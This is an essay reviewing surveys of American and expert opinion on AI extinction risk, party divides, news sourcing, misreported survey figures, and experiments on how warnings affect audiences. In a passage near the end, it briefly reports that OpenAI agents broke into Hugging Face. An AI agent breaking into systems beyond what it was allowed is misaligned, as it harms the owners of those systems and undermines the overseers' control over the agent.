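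In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If people had simply found the new evidence frightening, at least some conservatives would probably have become more worried too.

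Other polls also suggest the parties are moving apart. In a late-May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures four months later were 76% and 54%. The gap may not have grown by quite that much, since the pollsters differ, but President Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown between the two polls. Message tests by the research firm Engagious (2026) found that warnings from AI company leaders were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

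Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that Republicans have overtaken Democrats in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that it would. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. A change of president is a more likely explanation than anything people learned about AI, which would probably not have moved the two parties in opposite directions by about the same amount.

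Voters still agree more about policy than about the danger. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. But neither party has won much trust to handle AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In April, Fox News (2026) had reported 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, leaving about 3% for any other answer.

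### The same questions for the public and experts

In a study published in 2025, Pew asked the American public and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. Most of the experts had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Sixty-four percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. Few people in either group expected AI to improve personal relationships (7% of the public and 22% of the experts).

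The two groups shared some important concerns. Seventy percent of the experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Both groups also worried more about too little regulation than too much. Among the experts, 56% feared too little regulation. Among the public, 58% thought the government would not go far enough and 21% thought it would go too far, figures that RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* also cites.

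O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers using questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics had asked the public in 2023. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Less than 1% of the researchers said they didn't think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Both groups chose the same top three harms, which were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Worse customer service came fourth for the public, and reduced social interaction came fourth for the researchers. The researchers came from around the world and answered a year later than the British public, so small differences mean little.

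Among people with an opinion, researchers and the British public were about equally likely to want companies to get explicit permission before training AI on someone's text or images. The share was about 49% of the public and between 45% and 49% of the researchers. Among all respondents, it was 37% of the public, 47% of researchers at universities and 43% of those in industry. The public's share was lower because a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers.

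The groups therefore differ mainly about benefits. Bao and colleagues also compared their AI scientists with the public. They classed 41% of the scientists and 21% of the public as seeing both high risks and high benefits, and another 10% of the scientists and 25% of the public as skeptical. If skeptics are people who see high risks and few benefits, as the name suggests, 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks.

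That doesn't fit the picture of a panicking public and calm experts, but it also doesn't show that the experts are right about the benefits. Machine-learning researchers know better than a truck driver what AI can do, but they have no special knowledge of what employers will do with it. They are also a self-selected group, since people who expected AI to be useless would have been unlikely to make a career of it. Members of the public may be judging AI by the customer-service chatbots they have to deal with, which are real but limited evidence.

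None of these comparisons uses the same question about extinction for both groups. ESPAI asked researchers for a probability, while most pollsters ask the public how concerned they are. If all of ESPAI's respondents who saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction called themselves concerned, that would be 58% of them, which is within the range pollsters find among the public. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that any technology would end the human race. It found that 41% of all adults were concerned, compared with 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry, though those workers are not AI experts.

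Among the public, people who know AI better are often more afraid of extinction. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36% overall. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Yet in Pew's 2023 survey, 47% of people very familiar with AI were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 58% of those slightly familiar with it. Perhaps people who think AI is powerful are both more hopeful and more afraid, like the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey who thought AGI inevitable. Unless people who claim to know a great deal about AI greatly overestimate their knowledge, ignorance doesn't explain the fear of extinction.

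### How deep the fear goes

The title of Jain's article presents the opposite picture, of frightened experts and a public that doesn't care. That picture is based on the 25% of voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not list AI among their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Only about 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and also ranked AI in their top two, so roughly two-thirds of the 6% who ranked it that highly must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centers.

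But it is too strong to say that people don't care. Voters usually name problems that affect them now and that the parties disagree about, and 39% of Americans trust neither party on AI. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, they picked nuclear war most often (55%), yet elections are hardly ever about it. Few AI researchers put extinction first either (3.4% in the London survey).

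AI has probably become a more important political issue to the public. In AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a summary of 28 surveys, less than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue. The later figure of 6% counts people who named it as one of their top two issues, so part of the rise comes from the broader question. In June 2026, 74% of likely voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute expected AI to become more important politically.

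Some people may also say they expect extinction without giving it much thought. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 51% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. Someone who believes that can easily accept AI as one more possible cause. People's actions would be a better measure of how strongly they hold these beliefs.

So far, fear has not stopped people from using AI. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though it had changed the question slightly. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. Even someone who is very frightened has little reason to stop using a chatbot, because they would lose a useful tool and do nothing noticeable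 to prevent a catastrophe.

Many Americans also expect AI to be worse for the country than for themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 31% expected one on themselves. In the late-2024 survey, 72% were not worried that AI would cost them their job or cut their hours. People who expect AI to harm society but not themselves are presumably not thinking of extinction, which would kill them too.

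People outside the United States are often much more positive about AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes another Gallup finding, that people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more afraid of the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". People there may have heard more warnings, or may have learned from daily use what AI can do. They may also have more to lose, because someone with a secure office job has less reason to welcome a technology that might change everything than someone who has never had a good doctor or teacher nearby.

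## How news coverage passes warnings on, and what they do to listeners

Most people who worry about AI learned of the danger from a headline, a video or a friend who saw one, and have never read a survey of researchers or a company's risk report. Somebody had already chosen which expert to quote and which number to repeat, so the warning they heard may be stronger or weaker than the one the expert gave.

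### Whom reporters quote

Many of the people quoted in AI news work for technology companies. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times's AI coverage from January through March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. In an older study of six British news outlets, 33% of sources came from industry (Reuters Institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*) and about 17% were academics (Reuters Institute, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*). The studies covered different countries and years, so they don't show a trend.

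One reason is that much AI news begins with a company announcement. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles in the British study were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A reporter writing about a new model has to call the company that made it, which has a press office ready to answer before the deadline. A chief executive's warning about the company's own product is also bigger news than the same warning from a professor, because it seems to go against the company's interests.

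Barakat noticed that New York Times articles called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", which suggests that the real experts are inside the companies. Calling insiders "AI experts" also hides the money they have at stake.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 208 articles published in three American newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools, so quoting more insiders doesn't necessarily make the news more frightening. But all the articles appeared before ChatGPT, when few executives were warning the public about extinction.

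Reporters also like to quote opposing views. If a reporter balances one very worried researcher with one who isn't worried at all, readers will think the field is split between people who expect doom and people who rule it out, when many researchers are somewhere in between. Some outlets have also dismissed the danger themselves. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public discusses risk, cites a 2023 Nature editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and a Washington Post article that called the risk "purely hypothetical".

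Campaigners have started paying to reach people without going through reporters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a group that warns of extinction, pays popular video creators to cover the subject. The group's own YouTube videos had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow received 1.8 million.

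### How a number changes on the way

In March 2023 many people heard that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology used a version of this claim in a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*. They used another version that month in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, asking readers whether they would board a plane if half its engineers saw a 10% chance of a crash.

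The figure came from one version of one question in the 2022 ESPAI. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 answered that version, which asked about extinction or severe disempowerment from losing control of AI. Their median answer was 10%, so at least 81 people gave 10% or more. The version that named no cause had a median of 5%.

The talk and the essay each left out part of the survey question. The talk named loss of control as the cause but mentioned only extinction, not disempowerment. The essay included disempowerment but left out the cause. It also said that the survey had questioned more than 700 people, without mentioning that only 162 had answered this question. The comparison with a plane also made the estimate sound firmer than it was, because engineers can base an estimate on thousands of earlier flights, whereas these researchers were guessing about machines that nobody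 had built.

The claim was still closer to the truth than this history suggests, because the figure held up in 2023, when four times as many people answered the same question. The main fault was selection, because the campaigners quoted the version with the highest median. A skeptic could have used the same survey to announce that a quarter of AI researchers see no chance at all of an extremely bad outcome, since 25% of respondents answered 0% to that question, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

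Some news coverage also misreported the 2023 survey's numbers. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by saying that leading AI scientists see a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But the 5% came from questions that didn't mention control, and the median for the question about losing control was 10%. IFLScience called 5% the "mean prediction", although it was the median and the means were about 14% and 16%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* had already warned against thinking that a median of 5% means that about 5% of researchers expect disaster.

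Both of these errors made the researchers sound less worried than they were, so careless reporting of numbers doesn't always make a story more alarming. A headline like "researchers say there's a 5% chance" exaggerates in another way, by presenting thousands of scattered guesses as one agreed finding. Gizmodo also quoted the researchers' caution that such predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, but the many people who read only headlines would have missed it.

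Headlines on skeptical articles also leave out qualifications. Scientific American headlined its criticism of the survey "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", but the line below said only that the survey "may have been biased". Showing that the survey exaggerates the risks would require evidence of how large they really are, which nobody in the article claimed to have.

### How much of the coverage is about extinction

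The largest study of this question suggests that extinction was a small part of the news about AI, at least until late 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the 32,439 articles that described some effect of AI, good or bad, and, among those, the 16,312 that described a harm. The table shows how often this last group mentioned each kind of harm, and one article could mention several.

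| Kind of harm | Share of articles describing harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

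About 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of everything the team collected, therefore mentioned an existential risk. Nearly fourteen times as many, roughly 16,100, described an effect of AI but no harm, so presumably they described only benefits.

The exact shares are uncertain. GPT-4o sorted the harms into categories, and its choices often differed from those of the two researchers who sorted a sample by hand. The team also couldn't retrieve most of the articles it had found, many because of paywalls. More importantly, article counts don't measure how many people read each article. A reader may remember one widely shared story about extinction better than thirty about privacy.

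Outlets on the right mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than those on the left (9.1% against 6.8%). In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers found that right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones to its social, economic and environmental effects. But by September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. If news coverage caused that change, it must have been later coverage or a few big stories, not the usual mix of stories.

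Studies differ on how favorable news coverage of AI is. The Reuters Institute cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations" of AI. Vicsek and colleagues found a cautious tone in the American newspapers, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023, and found more critical reporting than earlier research had suggested. None of these studies found that doom dominated the news, but they all end before the incidents and resignations of 2026.

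### Whether extinction stories distract people

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, each with a short introduction. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in style.

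The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the others didn't move, the average would rise by 0.28. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third, every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

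The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). But the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error that extends to a fall of only about 0.2 points. Any distraction was therefore small and inconsistent. The paper's title claims a little more than its results support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talk of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

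The experiments did not test whether warnings about extinction distract institutions from other AI risks. Critics who accuse the industry of using extinction to postpone regulation are mostly talking about institutions. A person filling in a survey can call ten risks serious without giving anything up, but a legislator with time for one AI bill or an editor with one front page has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, counts Hoes and Gilardi's result against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulators as an open question.

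### What else a warning changes

A frightening warning can raise fear but lose some of its credibility. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read an article about catastrophic risks from AI that was fearful, hopeful about solutions, or a mixture of both, and the fourth was a control group. In the control group, 2% (roughly 6 people) rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 9% (roughly 27 people) of those who read the fearful article.

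But readers found the fearful article less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful one did slightly better than the fearful one, though the difference was not significant. The fearful article won the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. So campaigners have a reason to frighten readers if they want a pause, but little to gain from it if they want an ordinary regulator. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

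Who delivers the message may matter less than one would expect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation, but whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist made little difference. A more useful test for the dispute over exaggeration would be to give people the same extinction warning from the head of an AI company and from a retired professor, and ask how much they believed it.

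According to the argument that warnings about AI help sell it, the warnings make AI seem more powerful, and this makes people want to buy it. Hoes and Gilardi's capability ratings give some support to the first claim, since extinction headlines made AI seem more able to cause catastrophes. But people can think AI is capable of great harm without thinking it would be useful for everyday work such as bookkeeping.

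None of these experiments tested whether people who read a warning were more willing to buy. Fortune (2024) describes a simpler test in which researchers described products as either "AI" or "high tech". The "AI" label lowered people's intention to buy in every case. If AI's reputation for power attracted shoppers, the label should have raised it. Investors and business customers might react differently.

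Support for regulation is easy to raise in a survey, but few people act on it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

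About 43% of all participants then said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only around 3% signed one on the petition website. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. Battiston and colleagues concluded that making AI a political issue changes which policies people prefer but makes them less willing to mobilize. The statements were about work, so a warning of extinction might have a different effect. But the gap between 43% and 3% is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that measures only what people say they would do.

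### Whether audiences stop listening

People may stop reacting to a warning they have heard many times. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that years of prominent extinction warnings have not mobilized the public. They note that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

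Trippenbach and colleagues, who want more public pressure for AI safeguards, also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw several sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The method only compares messages with one another, so even the lowest-ranked message may persuade some people.

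This is also poor evidence that people have grown tired of the warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling to relate to a danger they have never experienced. All of these would apply the first time somebody heard the warning. To find out whether people are tired of it, researchers would have to compare people who have heard it often with people who have not.

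*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to that comparison. Among the 89 people surveyed at the Harvard book talk, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%, and people new to the subject changed their estimates most. Each further warning may have less effect, or people who already knew the arguments may have started with higher estimates, leaving less room for an increase. The survey had no control group, and people who have just heard a persuasive speaker may not feel the same way a month later.

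New evidence may revive a warning that people had stopped noticing. In July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) looked for an argument for AI safeguards that would persuade both conservatives and liberals. The most successful version began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and only then mentioned future catastrophes. Focus groups can't show how much the order mattered, but the result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people respond to things they can picture.

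Hardly any of this research measured how long the effects last. *Paper Summary*, a report on ten surveys, each of 50 Americans or Dutch people, found that articles and videos about extinction from AI raised awareness of the danger in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the article or video. It didn't follow up with participants, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

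Multiplying the effect of one story by the number of stories people see would be a mistake. Suppose each story raises a reader's concern by 0.28 points and half of the accumulated gain fades before the next one. Concern would then be 0.28 points above its starting level after one story, 0.42 after two and 0.49 after three, but it would never rise more than 0.56. The total would be smaller if people also react less to each repetition, and it could be much larger if frightened readers talk to their friends.

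The experiments also can't show how warnings affect people who have never heard them before. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read no headlines during the study, but its members had lived through the news coverage of 2023. The experiments therefore measured the effect of one more warning. If earlier coverage had already persuaded everyone open to persuasion, the experiments would find almost no effect, even though the coverage had changed many minds. Participants also read what the researchers gave them, whereas at home they can scroll past a warning or read a skeptic's reply.

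Surveys that follow the public for years avoid some of these problems but can't easily separate cause from effect. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* used a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025. Panel members had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed that AI research was having unintended consequences. Their opinion of AI scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025. The media they followed predicted their views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists. That could mean that news coverage has had little influence on opinions about AI, or that outlets of every political leaning have carried much the same warnings.
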